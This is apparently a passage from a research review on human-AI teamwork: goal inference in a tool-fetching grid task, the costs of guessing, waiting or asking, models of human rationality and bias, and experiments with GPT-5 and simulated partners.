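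Two partners who can each form conventions can therefore still fail to form them with each other. With the new prompt, two copies of GPT-5 were brief and accurate, at least in the trial games that Jones and colleagues had used to develop the prompt. They suggest that partners need to start with similar ways of interpreting the figures, and that the ability to form conventions belongs to the pair and not to either member. Reporting accuracy separately for each describer would help to test this. If most errors came when GPT-5 had to choose, for instance, the problem would lie in how it matches a human comparison to a picture.

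Other findings that Jones and colleagues cite suggest that the outcome depends on the task and the training. In a game where the same player was always the describer, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found that two AI partners also failed. When Vaduguru and colleagues (2025) trained models to be both understood and brief, human listeners did form conventions with them. Jones and colleagues used the October 2025 version of GPT-5 with low reasoning effort, so the size of the gap may be different for current models.

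The same kind of mismatch can arise on the grid, where the 2021 fetcher infers nothing from a deliberate step away from both stations. The fetcher would do well with a partner programmed to take the shortest path, and people do well with human partners who look for the intention behind a detour, but a person and the fetcher may still not work well together.

### A machine partner in a game with mixed motives

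Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, kept the rules the same and varied the partner in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Unlike in tool-fetching, the players' interests were partly opposed, and the players could talk. If both cooperated in a round, each earned 30 points, but a player who defected against a cooperator earned 37 and left the other with nothing. The experiment had 234 participants, and the AI partner was GPT-5.2.

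When they could chat before every round, people cooperated about eight percentage points more with the AI than with another person, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Their strategies differed more. The most common strategy with the AI was unconditional cooperation, used by an estimated 40% of participants, compared with 15% when the partner was human. The most common strategy with a human was tit-for-tat (cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move), used by an estimated 40%, compared with none when the partner was the AI.

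Anwar and Georgalos warn that these estimates can't cleanly separate the two strategies, because both lead to the same moves as long as nobody defects. They attribute the differences to the human players because the AI opened cooperatively and rarely defected first. But people have good reason to stop tracking the moves of a partner that reliably cooperates, so they may have been responding to how the AI played rather than to the fact that it was an AI.

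The experiment included no human pairs who played without chat, the condition closest to a silent worker and fetcher. In the earlier research that Anwar and Georgalos review, people were most clearly reluctant to cooperate with machines in games played once without communication, where they also felt less guilty about exploiting a machine. If that attitude extends to a machine's time, a worker may not take the fetcher's waiting into account the way Török's participants did their partner's share of the route.

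### What can be put down to the machine

The tool-fetching studies by Suriadinata and colleagues and by Amitai and colleagues used a program as the fetcher in every condition. Without a human fetcher to compare it with, we can't attribute any of the results to the partner being a machine. Ho and colleagues' experiments on showing don't provide that comparison. Participants did make their goal clearer to a human partner, but their instructions and pay also differed from those in the tool-fetching studies.

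The limited evidence suggests that the machine is not the main reason workers were unclear. Vollmer and colleagues' participants slowed down and repeated themselves for a robot. The explicit request in the 2021 experiment apparently made paths clearer, and feedback improved people's steering in Belsare and colleagues' study, even though the partner was a machine throughout. People evidently make some effort for a machine, but these studies do not show whether they would make more for a human.

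A machine helper can differ from a human one both in what the worker believes about it and in how it behaves. In the tangram game, changing GPT-5's style changed many people's beliefs about it, but most of the gap in accuracy remained. In tool-fetching, too, the helper's behaviour may matter more than whether it is labelled human or machine. A worker who sees the fetcher ignore a hint has reason to stop hinting, whether the fetcher is a human or a machine.

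An experiment could separate the effect of the label from the effect of the partner's behaviour by telling half the workers that the fetcher is a person and half that it is an AI, and by using a real person as the fetcher for half of each group. With 32 workers in each of the four groups, both comparisons would be between 64 people and 64 others, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. The label would be affecting workers if they were clearer whenever they believed they had a human partner. If they were clearer only when a person was really fetching the tool, the cause would be something in the program's behaviour, which its designers could change.

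## What the helper gains by anticipating, waiting or asking

A helper that doesn't yet know a person's goal can act on its best guess, wait until the person's movements reveal the goal, or ask. The fetcher in the 2021 experiment waited.

### A robot that predicts the next task

Liu, Hamrick and colleagues (2016), in *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration*, tested early guessing with people on MTurk. They recruited 234 participants and analysed data from 196, excluding 32 who failed attention checks and six because of an error in the experiment. Each participant directed a cartoon person on a scooter and worked with a virtual robot to clear five or six tasks from the screen as fast as possible. Either player could do some of the tasks alone. The others needed both players at once, so whoever arrived first had to wait for the other.

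Everyone played 15 layouts with each of three robots, for a total of 45 trials. The fixed robot worked out the best division of the tasks at the start and changed it only when it became impossible to follow. The reactive robot replanned each time the person reached a task. The predictive robot replanned while the person was still on the way. For half of the participants, it received the person's choice as soon as they clicked on a task. For the other half, it inferred the choice from the scooter's movement, using Bayes' rule and a noisy-rational model.

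| Comparison | Time saved per trial | Gain in rating (7-point scale) | Extra tasks the robot did alone, out of 39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive against fixed | 0.52 s | 0.72 | 1.2 |
| Predictive, inferring the goal, against reactive | 0.47 s | 0.91 | 4.0 |
| Predictive, knowing the goal, against reactive | 0.69 s | 1.44 | 2.3 |

All these differences are statistically significant. Participants also said after every nine trials which robot they preferred, and they increasingly preferred the predictive one as they gained experience. In the final ranking, they put the predictive robot first, the reactive robot second and the fixed robot third.

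The robot that had to infer the goal was wrong 27% of the time overall, and 15% to 41% of the time depending on the layout. It still saved about two thirds as much time as the robot that knew the goal. The fairer estimate of the time lost to its errors is 0.22 seconds per trial. Comparing the two groups directly gives 0.34 seconds, but the group whose robot knew the goal seems to have been about 0.12 seconds faster with the reactive robot too.

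Part of the saving probably came from fewer clashes. The player and the fixed robot went for the same task 18% of the time, compared with 9% for the robot that inferred the goal and 1.5% for the one that knew it. But the size of the saving is specific to these layouts, which Liu and colleagues picked because simulations suggested that the reactive and predictive robots would perform very differently there, each doing better in some of them.

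### Why wrong guesses cost so little

The predictive robot allowed for imprecise movement towards the current task, but unrealistically assumed that the person would then follow the best joint plan to the end. Liu and colleagues suggest that this did little harm because the robot kept replanning. If the person did something unexpected, the robot worked out the best plan from the new positions, so a wrong guess affected only the moves it made before the next correction. For example, a robot that heads the wrong way for two steps loses at most four steps, two going out and two coming back.

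This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The predictive robot differed from the reactive one in both how often it replanned and how early it had information about the goal. Testing a robot that predicted the goal once and kept to its plan would have shown how much of the benefit depends on replanning.

Mistakes are harder to recover from in the tool-fetching task. If the fetcher has walked m steps from the toolbox with the wrong tool, it needs m steps to go back and another to pick up the right one, so the mistake adds 2m + 1 steps in total. Replanning keeps m small, but the fetcher still has to go back to the toolbox.

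The experiment also provides little evidence about how people move, because participants didn't steer. They clicked on a task, and the scooter followed a fixed curve that swung to one side before turning towards the task, so they couldn't make their path clearer for a robot that was guessing. Liu and colleagues added the curve so that the robot would make mistakes, since a straight line would have revealed the goal almost immediately. The 27% therefore reflects the curve they chose.

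In *Visual Proactivity* (Bo, Bejarano and colleagues, 2026), 30 people walked freely as they carried an object to one of four places, and a robot came to meet them. One version of the robot headed for the person's current position, and another headed for where it predicted the person would be in 2.5 seconds. People rated the predicting version higher for its timing and its contribution to fluent teamwork. This supports the ratings from 2016, but it can't confirm the time savings because Bo and colleagues don't report whether prediction made the handover faster.

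They also tried a robot that predicted the person's goal and, if a different goal would suit the pair better, steered towards that one to change the person's mind. If this hint failed, the robot asked aloud. In the trials they analysed for the two places nearest the robot, people switched goals without being asked 54% of the time, and the robot had to ask in 16%. In the rest, it went along with the person's choice. People rated this version highly as well, although its trials took 8.3 seconds longer on average.

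### When a question is worth a step

In the original tool-fetching task, the fetcher could ask the worker about the goal, but asking and answering used up that step for both of them. Mirsky and colleagues recommend asking at the first step where ambiguity about the goal does harm, which is step six in their example. A fetcher that asks sooner may waste a step on something the worker was about to reveal anyway, while one that asks later may already have spent steps waiting.

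The small grid from the first section, with station A at (3,3) and station B at (3,0), illustrates the calculation. Suppose the toolbox is one step from the fetcher, and the worker first steps right, which could lead to either station. The fetcher is now at the toolbox but doesn't know which tool to take.

If the goal is A and the worker picks a shortest route at random, the fetcher can identify the goal at step 2 on six of the ten routes that begin this way, at step 3 on three and at step 4 on one, so it would wait 1.5 steps on average. If the goal is B, the fetcher can't identify it until the worker stops at step 4, a wait of three steps. With a probability of 0.50 for each station, the expected wait is 2.25 steps. Asking takes one step, which saves 1.25 steps on average.

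Asking before moving would have been a mistake, because it takes one step every time, and half of the routes to A begin with a step up, which makes the question unnecessary. A fetcher that walks to the toolbox first and asks only if it still needs to will use 0.5 steps on questions when the goal is A and one when it is B, or 0.75 on average. If the toolbox is three steps away, asking saves no time, because even on the least clear route the worker's next action will reveal the goal, and waiting for it takes one step, the same as a question.

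### Choosing what to ask

With many stations, the fetcher also has to decide what to ask. Mirsky and colleagues ran simulations with 400 stations on a 50 × 50 grid. Their fetcher waited until it reached the toolbox, then asked whether the goal was in one half of the remaining candidates, and repeated this until it knew the goal. A perfect plan took 65 steps on average. Their fetcher needed 3.65 steps more than the perfect plan, while the best strategy that ignored this timing needed 7.25 more than the perfect plan.

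They left out the obvious question, "What is your goal?", because it would always take the same number of steps. If asking it takes one step, like any other question in that task, it is faster than their best strategy, which takes 3.65 steps. Choosing questions carefully is therefore useful only if an open question is unavailable or takes more steps than a narrow one.

Macke and colleagues made the price depend on the question. In their simulations, a question costs half a step, plus an amount for each station it names. At 0.1 per station, asking about three stations costs 0.8 steps. The value of a question is

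expected extra cost without asking − Σ P(answer) × expected extra cost after that answer,

where the extra cost is what the team loses compared with a fetcher that knew the goal from the start. The fetcher estimates it from the number of steps during which it expects not to know its best move. It then searches for the set of stations that gives the largest difference between value and price, and asks only if the value is higher.

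Suppose the worker's goal is equally likely to be any of four stations. The tools for stations 1 and 2 are in a toolbox to the fetcher's left, and the tools for stations 3 and 4 are in one to its right. The worker's path will reveal the goal in two more steps, so a fetcher that doesn't ask will wait two steps before it knows which way to go.

| Question | Price | Chance that the answer shows which way to go | Expected saving | Net gain |
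|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it station 1 or 2? | 0.7 | 100% | 2 | 1.3 |
| Is it station 1 or 3? | 0.7 | 0% | 0 | −0.7 |
| Is it station 1? | 0.6 | 25% | 0.5 | −0.1 |

The first two questions both halve the number of candidates, but only the first helps the fetcher move. The third takes less effort to ask but still isn't worth asking.

Macke and colleagues tested this method on 100 random layouts with 50 stations and five toolboxes. It consistently did better than never asking, and it asked 23% fewer questions when the penalty for each station named rose from zero to 0.5. Asking helped less when workers tended to choose nearby stations, because their paths soon revealed the goal. In that case, two simpler rules did slightly better if there was no penalty for naming stations.

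The simulated worker always answered truthfully and never took a wrong step. In the slides for their talk, Macke and colleagues list as a limitation that the fetcher must know perfectly how its teammate would pursue each goal. With a human worker, a single mistake could lead the fetcher to rule out the true goal, and it would then not ask about it.

The language-model agents in *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) make the same comparison, asking a user for details only if the expected improvement in the result outweighs the burden of the question. They did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. *PACT* (2026), which tested a household robot with simulated people, likewise found that the benefit came from asking selectively, not from asking more. But Dong and colleagues, like Macke and colleagues, chose the value for this burden themselves,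 and the actual burden on a person would have to be measured.

### What people think of being asked

Mannem, Macke and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Cost of Interruptions in Human-Robot Teaming*, tried to measure how much interruptions hinder a team by setting up the tool-fetching task in a real room. Thirty students walked to one of four stations while remembering ten words, such as city names, which they wrote down on arrival. Each station required a pen of a different colour, which a wheeled robot brought. A metronome set a pace of one square every five seconds, about as long as a question and its answer took.

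Each student did one control trial without a question and then 15 trials with one. The robot asked from 1.2, 3, 4.2 or 5 metres away, either at the start or on the way. It asked whether the student was going to a particular station, whether their station had a particular shape in its name, or simply "What station are you going to?"

The questions had little visible effect on memory. Students recalled 75.3% of the words in the control trial and between 74.9% and 75.8% in the various conditions with a question. Only one of 27 comparisons was significant, and one or two would be by chance alone. With just 30 control trials, though, the margin of error is about six percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a loss of half a word out of ten. (Mannem and colleagues also report a measure called accuracy, which should be about 74% in the control trial by their own formula. They give 52%,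 so recall is the safer figure.)

Students rated the robot as less helpful in every condition where it asked a question (p < 0.01), although the difference was often less than one point on a five-point scale. They found it significantly more distracting only when it asked the open question or spoke from five metres away, so the paper's conclusion that the interrupting robot seemed more distracting is too broad.

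The comparison with the control trial is doubtful because three of the five questionnaire items covered whether the question was distracting, whether the information was easy to convey and whether it was effective. The control trial involved no question and no information to convey. Students were unlikely to report distraction from a question they never heard, so some increase in reported distraction was to be expected in the other trials. The control trial also always came first, when students may have been fresher and less bored with the robot.

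Another problem is that the students never saw a benefit from answering, because a hidden operator controlled the robot and it brought the right pen whatever they said. In practice, a robot asks because it would otherwise have to wait or guess. People may mind a question less if they have seen the same robot wait beside the pens or bring the wrong one. To measure whether asking is worthwhile, the experiment would need to compare the robot that asks with one that waits or guesses.

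The result for the open question still helps decide what the fetcher should ask. "What station are you going to?" always gives the fetcher all the information it needs, but to answer it, students had to name three shapes while remembering ten words. A penalty for asking that depends only on the number of stations in the question leaves out this effort.

Mannem and colleagues also suggest that a robot should ask while it is close to the person, even if the question might prove unnecessary, which conflicts with the advice to ask only at the last useful moment. The evidence for this suggestion is weak, because the robot's speaker stayed at the same volume throughout and the question may have been harder to hear at five metres.

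### How much time a clear path saves

A team would need to guess, wait and ask less if the person's path were clear from the start. Faria, Melo and Paiva (2025) measured this benefit in *Teammates, Am I Clear?*, using simulations in which all the teammates were artificial. A leader knew the order in which the pair had to deal with several targets, and a follower had to infer each target from the leader's movements. The leader either took the most efficient actions or chose actions that distinguished the current target from the others.

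In the first task, the leader and follower had to meet at each of six food items to collect it. With a legible leader, they finished significantly sooner on five of seven grid sizes and about equally fast on the other two. The follower identified each item half a step to one step sooner on grids up to 8 × 8, and 8 to 17 steps sooner on larger grids, where the leader had more room to choose a distinctive path.

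In the second task, the teams hunted seven fleeing prey. On a 10 × 10 grid, teams with a legible leader needed about 90 steps and the others about 113. On a 15 × 15 grid, a legible leader still helped the follower identify the next prey sooner, but both kinds of team took about 135 steps. On the largest grid, 20 × 20, legibility helped neither the follower nor the team. Faria and colleagues suggest that a leader who concentrates on signalling gives the prey more time to gather, and that this cancels out the benefit. They propose a leader that switches between legible and efficient behaviour as needed.

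These results show that legible movement can make a team faster, but not how much time a human worker would save. The artificial leader always moved distinctively, while people in the 2021 experiment did not do so consistently, even when asked. The follower also always interpreted the leader's movements in a way that matched how the leader signaled the target. The fetcher may not understand a person's signal, as the step away from both stations showed.

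### Who pays for an unclear path

To compare guessing with the other two responses, suppose the same small grid, with the toolbox one step away and a first step to the right. The fetcher picks a tool at random and turns back as soon as the worker's path shows that the choice was wrong. If the goal is A, a wrong guess adds one, three or five steps, depending on the route, and two on average. If the goal is B, it adds five. Because the guess is right half the time, guessing adds an average of one step for A and two and a half for B.

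| Response | Steps the fetcher loses if the goal is A | If the goal is B | On average | What it demands of the worker while walking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 1.5 | 3 | 2.25 | Nothing |
| Guessing | 1 | 2.5 | 1.75 | Nothing |
| Asking | 1 | 1 | 1 | One step and an interruption |

Guessing is better than waiting here because there are only two stations. With four stations and the same delays, the guess would be wrong three times out of four and lose 2.6 steps on average. Guessing was practical for the 2016 robot because it could abandon a wrong task at any moment without returning anything.

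Asking takes the fewest steps in this example, but whether it saves the worker time depends on who will reach the station last. If the fetcher will arrive last, answering interrupts the worker but doesn't delay the run, because the worker would otherwise have spent that step waiting at the station for a tool. If the worker will arrive last, answering delays the whole run by a step, whereas a short wait by the fetcher might not have delayed anyone. A fetcher that counts only its own steps will therefore ask too often.

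A helper's question can also delay other helpers. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model several agents that share one person, who can answer only one question at a time. The model has separate costs for notifying the person, for the time they spend answering and for each agent's delay. An agent that asks for something it could have found out by itself may hold up another that has no alternative to asking. The best order depends on all the waiting questions, so no agent can work out its own priority alone. In simulations, the policy Wang and colleagues propose reduced total costs by 18% to 31% on average compared with three standard rules. They also tested it with language-model agents, but not with human participants.

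Mirsky and colleagues' fetcher can't walk and ask in the same step, so it should hold its question until it needs the answer. In Wang and colleagues' model, an agent can instead post a question and do other work until the person has time to reply, and having more of that work can make it better to ask sooner. A fetcher with a long walk to the toolbox could likewise message the worker when it sets off, then withdraw the question if it can tell the goal from the worker's path before the worker replies.

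## Modelling people who make mistakes

Whether a helper guesses, waits or asks, it needs to estimate how reliably a person's steps indicate their goal. To estimate this, Hanina and colleagues analysed all 720 runs of the 2021 tool-fetching experiment. They calculated a score for each square of each layout instead of fitting one rationality parameter for everyone.

### A score for every square

The score of a square s is

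R(s) = number of optimal moves from s / number of moves from s.

A move is optimal if it lies on a shortest route from the worker's current square to the goal, so a worker who has strayed can still make optimal moves from there. If people leave a square 40 times and 36 of those moves are optimal, R, the proportion of optimal moves, is 0.9.

The sixteen layouts have 870 squares, and participants visited 399 of them. R was close to 1 in 237 of the visited squares (59%), between 0.5 and 0.9 in about 30%, and below 0.1 in 40 (10%). Hanina and colleagues conclude that people's rationality varied significantly from square to square.

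Much of that variation is probably chance. The shortest routes in the sixteen layouts add up to 68 steps, so 45 people made at least 3,060 moves, or about eight per visited square. Every run includes a move from the starting square, so the other squares average fewer. A square that people leave only once can score only 0 or 1. Hanina and colleagues note that most of the lowest scores come from a single wrong move by one person, but the same problem affects the high scores. One correct move out of one gives the same R as 45 out of 45, although the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is 2.5% to 100% for the first and 92% to 100% for the second.

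A common remedy is to add one imaginary correct move and one imaginary wrong move to the count for each square. A single wrong move then gives a score of 0.33 instead of 0, a single correct move gives 0.67 instead of 1, and 45 correct moves out of 45 still give 0.98.

The 471 unvisited squares are a bigger problem. Hanina and colleagues give these squares a score of zero, which converts to a rationality parameter of zero, meaning random movement. They leave the squares out of their summary of the scores, so the zeros don't affect it. But a fetcher that used the zeros would learn nothing about the goal from a step in more than half of all squares, because someone who moves at random is equally likely to take any step, whatever the goal.

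Each layout had only one goal, so few people walked towards the other stations. The gaps would therefore matter most when a worker wanted one of those other stations. Suppose one station is on the left and one on the right, and all 45 people went right. The scores would describe the squares on the right well, but a worker who later headed left would soon reach squares where the model predicts random steps.

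Hanina and colleagues suggest filling the gaps by spreading each score to neighbouring squares. That would help near the usual routes but not on the far side of the board. A better approach might be to group squares by a feature that every layout has, such as the distance to the goal or the number of directions that lead closer to it.

They also pooled the three instruction groups. Splitting the scores by group would leave fewer than three moves per visited square, but fitting one parameter to each whole group would use about a thousand moves. That analysis could test the claim that people became less efficient when asked to be clear, if it allowed for each person's habits.

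### From the score to a rationality parameter

Hanina and colleagues convert R into the rationality parameter λ with the formula

λ(s) = 1 / |log(R(s) + ε)| − 1 / |log ε|,

up to a constant factor. The number ε is 0.00001 and keeps the formula defined when R is 0 or 1. For R = 0.5, this gives 1.443 − 0.087 = 1.36. For R = 0.9, it gives 9.49 − 0.09 = 9.41, rounded at the end.

These values don't agree with the noisy-rational formula that λ comes from. If a person has two possible actions and one is better by d, that formula says they choose the better one with probability

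R = 1 / (1 + exp(−λd)), and therefore λ = log(R / (1 − R)) / d.

The table compares the two for d = 1.

| Share of optimal moves, R | λ from the conversion | λ implied by the noisy-rational formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.36 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9.41 | 2.20 |
| 1 | About 100,000 | Infinite |

Someone who picks the better of two actions half the time is choosing at random, so λ should be zero. With λ = 1.36, the noisy-rational formula predicts the better action 80% of the time. With λ = 9.41, it predicts one error in about 12,000 moves instead of one in ten. Changing the constant factor can't fix this, because a factor that turned 1.36 into zero would also turn 9.41 into zero. The value for R = 1 also depends almost entirely on ε, and would be about 1,000 if ε were 0.001.

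This doesn't affect the published results, which are scores, not converted values. But a fetcher that used the converted values would rule stations out far too quickly.

The λ implied by a given R also depends on how many directions lead closer to the goal. A wrong step leaves the worker two steps farther from the goal than a right one would, so in an open square, an R of 0.9 implies λ = 1.10 if two of the four directions lead closer and λ = 1.65 if only one does.

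We can roughly estimate a single λ for everyone from the published counts. In the fourteen layouts where clarity took no extra steps, 90 of the 630 runs were inefficient. If each of these contained one or two wrong steps, people went wrong on 3% to 6% of their moves, which implies a λ between about 1.4 and 2.2. The 2021 fetcher's rule of multiplying a station's probability by 0.05 fits this range well. In the noisy-rational model, a wrong step is exp(−2λ) times as likely as a right one, which is about 0.05 when λ is 1.5.

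### Slips, habits and differences between people

A noisy-rational model treats mistakes as random slips, so one wrong step doesn't make another more likely. Slips delay goal inference but rarely make it wrong for long, because the person's later steps usually indicate their actual goal.

Systematic errors and habits do not cancel out like this. Suppose a worker in the small grid always goes right before going up. On every trip to station A, the first three steps make a noisy-rational fetcher favour station B, however often it has seen this worker do the same.

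Laidlaw and Dragan explain in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) why the fetcher doesn't learn. In a noisy-rational model with a known goal, a person's past actions don't affect the model's prediction of what they will do next from a given position. In their example, a commuter takes route A four days in a row although route B is shorter, and the model still predicts route B on the fifth day.

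A version with two routes shows how a model could learn the habit. Suppose the noisy-rational model gives route A a probability of 0.27 on any day. After a person takes route A for four days, the model's prediction for the fifth is still 0.27. Suppose instead that A is the usual route for 27% of people and B for the other 73%, and that everyone takes their usual route nine days out of ten. After one day on A, the probability that A is this person's usual route is 0.77. After four days it is almost 1, so the prediction for the fifth day is 0.90.

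Laidlaw and Dragan apply this idea to policies, which specify what to do in every situation. They assume the probability that a person follows a policy π is proportional to exp(β · J(π)), where J(π) is the policy's expected total reward and β is a rationality parameter. The helper updates these probabilities as it watches the person act.

In the cooking game Overcooked, this model predicted real people's actions far better than the noisy-rational one. It did about as well as a model trained on much more human data, although it learned each player's habits during a single game of less than three minutes. A helper using this model also cooperated better than one using a noisy-rational model, but that test used a simulated human partner.

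Other systematic errors come from not planning far enough ahead. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models a person who plans part of the way, carries out that part and then plans again. In one example, a simulated player in a maze picks up a key and later has to go back for a second one to reach a blue gem. When the player turns back, the paper's method switches its estimate of the goal to the blue gem. The noisy-rational method still rates a yellow gem as more likely, because it treats undoing a move as ordinary noise.

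Eight people judged the player's goal in ten paths of this kind. Their average judgments correlated at 0.89 with the planning model and 0.51 with the noisy-rational one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also had five people play. Three quarters of the way through, the planning model's best guess was right 79% of the time in the maze, which had three possible goals. They don't report the noisy-rational model's results on these games, so there is little evidence that the planning model is better at inferring real people's goals.

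The maze example suggests that when a worker reverses a step, the fetcher should give the step back more weight than the step it undoes, rather than letting the two cancel. A worker who turns back has probably noticed a mistake.

Some consistent departures from the efficient route reflect preferences, not mistakes. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an Overcooked player who dislikes onions and uses only tomatoes. A helper that had learned to cooperate only with efficient partners spoiled this player's tomato soup. Biased attention, by contrast, can make people act as if some objects were not there. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025), Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues estimate this bias from a person's actions instead of treating its effects as a sign of what the person wants.

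People also differ, so a setting that is right for the average person can be wrong for everybody. Suppose half the workers are careful, with λ = 2, and half are careless, with λ = 0.5. After a first step up in the small grid, the probability of B should fall from 0.50 to 0.03 for a careful worker but only to 0.32 for a careless one. A fetcher that assumes λ = 1 for everyone calculates 0.18. That is correct if the fetcher can't tell which kind of worker it has, but it makes the fetcher too hesitant with careful workers and too confident with careless ones. After a few runs with the same worker, the fetcher could estimate that person's λ and use it instead.

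People also differ in how they divide up a task. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested four Overcooked helpers with 25 people. The one trained with the widest range of human-like conventions scored 3.68 on average, compared with 2.08 to 2.48 for the others and 3.25 for an expert human partner. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) tested a helper that infers its partner's strategy during the game. It scored highest in most layouts when paired with programs, but a simpler helper did better in a layout where neither player could finish a dish alone.

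Programs at an early stage of training are a poor substitute for less skilled people. *On the Pitfalls of Learning to Cooperate with Self Play Agents* (2024) found that the two behave very differently.

It can also be hard to distinguish the effects of a person's goal from those of their errors. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, proposes a rationality parameter that varies from place to place, much like the scores for each square. Lerner explains that data from one person can't separate the parameter from the scores. Someone who keeps away from a corner may dislike it or may be bad at getting there. Data from several people with the same goal would help, because their errors would differ. Lerner planned experiments with human data but did not carry them out.

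### What people think the AI is doing

A person's next step may also depend on what they think the helper is about to do. *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (Yu, Kasumba and colleagues, 2024) models these beliefs as well as people's mistakes. In the main task, a person and an AI move around an 8 × 8 grid, and each can reach one star and one triangle. They score if they end on the same symbol without colliding, and they can't talk to each other.

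To learn how people move, Yu and colleagues told 190 people on MTurk which goal to reach and recorded their games with an AI. A neural network trained on these recordings correctly predicted 79% of moves by people whose games it had not seen. Predictions based on the assumption that people take the shortest path were correct for only 45% of moves.

When two directions are equally short, a model that predicts one of them will miss many efficient moves. People may also have stepped aside to avoid the AI, so they didn't necessarily go wrong on 55% of their moves. In a version with nobody else on the grid, the shortest-path assumption predicted 71% of moves and the network predicted 84%.

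To model what people believe, Yu and colleagues assumed that they watch the AI and apply Bayes' rule:

belief in goal g ∝ prior belief in g × π(first move | g) × π(second move | g) × …

Here π is how people expect the AI to move if it has goal g. In the new model, people expect it to move as the network predicts a person would, including any mistakes, while in the standard version they expect it to take the shortest path.

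Yu and colleagues tested both versions on 200 people, who each watched 25 recorded paths and said which of two goals the other player was trying to reach. They were right 59% of the time, not much better than guessing. The new model matched 58% of their answers and the standard one 50%.

This is weak support for the new model. Always predicting that people would name the true goal matched 59% of answers. On a loss that penalizes confident errors, where lower is better, the new model scored 0.75 and the standard one 0.93. Always giving each goal a probability of one half would score 0.69, so the new model was too sure of what people would infer.

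The paths may not have contained enough information, so the 59% isn't evidence that people are bad at reading movement, either. In another experiment, 300 people judged paths of four to eight moves. They were right 55% to 60% of the time when the AI took the shortest path or moved like a person. They did significantly better with an AI that had been rewarded in training for moves that would reveal its goal to the modelled observer.

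For the final test, Yu and colleagues assigned 400 people to one of five AI partners. Each person played 30 games and earned five cents whenever both players reached the same symbol. The most successful partner had trained with simulated people who acted on their beliefs about its goal. It did significantly better than a partner trained with simulated people who ignored its goal (p < 0.0001), which in turn did better than one trained only with copies of itself (p < 0.0001). The order was the same in a simpler version of the task with 300 people.

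Yu and colleagues show the average scores only in charts, but they describe one layout in which the difference was large. The partner that took beliefs into account moved up, towards the star, and 10 of 12 people went to the star too. The partner trained with copies of itself moved down without making its goal clear, and only 5 of 13 people chose the same symbol as it did. Yu and colleagues picked this layout as an illustration, so it is weak evidence of the typical gain. In another layout the two partners did about equally well, because most of the AIs waited for the person to show a preference.

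The assumption about beliefs can also lower the AI partner's score when it is wrong. In simulations with people who acted on the AI's apparent goal, the partner that took beliefs into account scored 0.77 and the one that didn't scored 0.66. With simulated people who ignored the AI's goal, the partner that took beliefs into account did worse, scoring 0.58 against 0.63. The real participants apparently did pay attention to the AI's goal. In the final test, a model that included their beliefs about it predicted 73% of their moves, compared with 61% for a model that assigned them a goal at random.

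The fetcher can't gain in the same way, because the worker's station is fixed and there is no shared choice to influence. But it would still need to model the worker's beliefs, because a worker who thinks the fetcher has already understood may take careless steps.

### Training with imperfect and adapting partners

The partner that did best in Yu and colleagues' experiment had practised with simulated people. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) had already found that agents trained only with copies of themselves did poorly when they played Overcooked with real people. Agents trained with even a simple model of human play did significantly better. Later approaches differ mainly in what they assume about people.

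Bansal, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Bias for Human-AI Ad Hoc Teamwork*, built known human biases into a set of artificial partners to avoid the expense of collecting human data. They then trained a helper to do well with all of these partners. The project page *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* lists confirmation bias, anchoring and loss aversion as examples of the biases. The helper did better in Overcooked than helpers trained with unbiased partners, but the paper's abstract mentions no human participants. The method depends on choosing the right biases. Loss aversion, for example, may explain why someone avoids a risky move, but not why a worker with nothing to lose takes three steps to the right before moving up.

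Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination*, started from human data instead. In their game, a pedestrian and a vehicle approach a crossing, and each player controls the speed of one of them. Changing speed uses up points, crossing first earns 50, and a collision is expensive for both. The researchers recorded 3,456 games between 96 people and compared those that went well with those that didn't. They identified three principles:

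- **Outcome predictability:** it becomes clear early who will go first.
- **Value alignment:** one player claims priority and the other yields.
- **Advantage awareness:** the player with the better starting position or speed usually goes first, and the vehicle has some priority because a collision costs it less.

Yang and colleagues wrote these principles into the prompts of five language models and tested the models on short stretches of recorded human games. The models were too slow to play live, so the researchers trained a small network to imitate one model's decisions. Twenty-four new people then played against four such networks, each based on a different prompt.

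With the network that followed the principles, the two players' combined score was nearly four times as high as with a network whose prompt only described the game. It was 43% higher than in the games between two people, although those involved different participants, but only 12% higher than with a network whose prompt put avoiding collisions first. Participants believed they might be playing against each other, so the result doesn't show how they would treat a partner they knew to be an AI.

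The researchers also trained networks to imitate the human players. In games between programs, none of these did as well as the network that followed the principles. The network trained only on the most successful human games did worse than those also trained on less successful games. Yang and colleagues suggest it had never learned to recover when coordination began to fail. A fetcher trained only on efficient paths could have the same problem after a worker's first wrong step.

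*NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) deals with people who adapt to the helper while it adapts to them. Two adapting programs trained together tend to develop habits that work only with each other. Programs trained this way always succeeded with their training partners, but only 19% of the time with partners from other training runs.

Biswas and colleagues therefore train in stages. They begin with a set of simple partners that never adapt, and train a second set to adapt to the first. They then freeze the second set and train the helper with it. This approach assumes that people adapt by working out what the helper is doing, but don't reason much further about what the helper thinks of them.

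They tested the method in a version of Overcooked with three possible recipes, where both players had to settle on the same one without talking. The helper succeeded 82% of the time with adapting programs it had not been paired with before, compared with 63% for the same design trained only with partners that didn't adapt. Training in stages also improved the success rates of five other designs. However, the unfamiliar partners came from the same training procedure as the familiar ones, which favours helpers trained in stages.

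The comparison with real people therefore matters more. Twenty-five people played two rounds of five games with the new helper and two with the strongest rival. They completed the dish in 80% of games with the new helper and 52% with the rival (p = 0.024). They improved from game to game only with the new helper, which they found more adaptive and less rushed.

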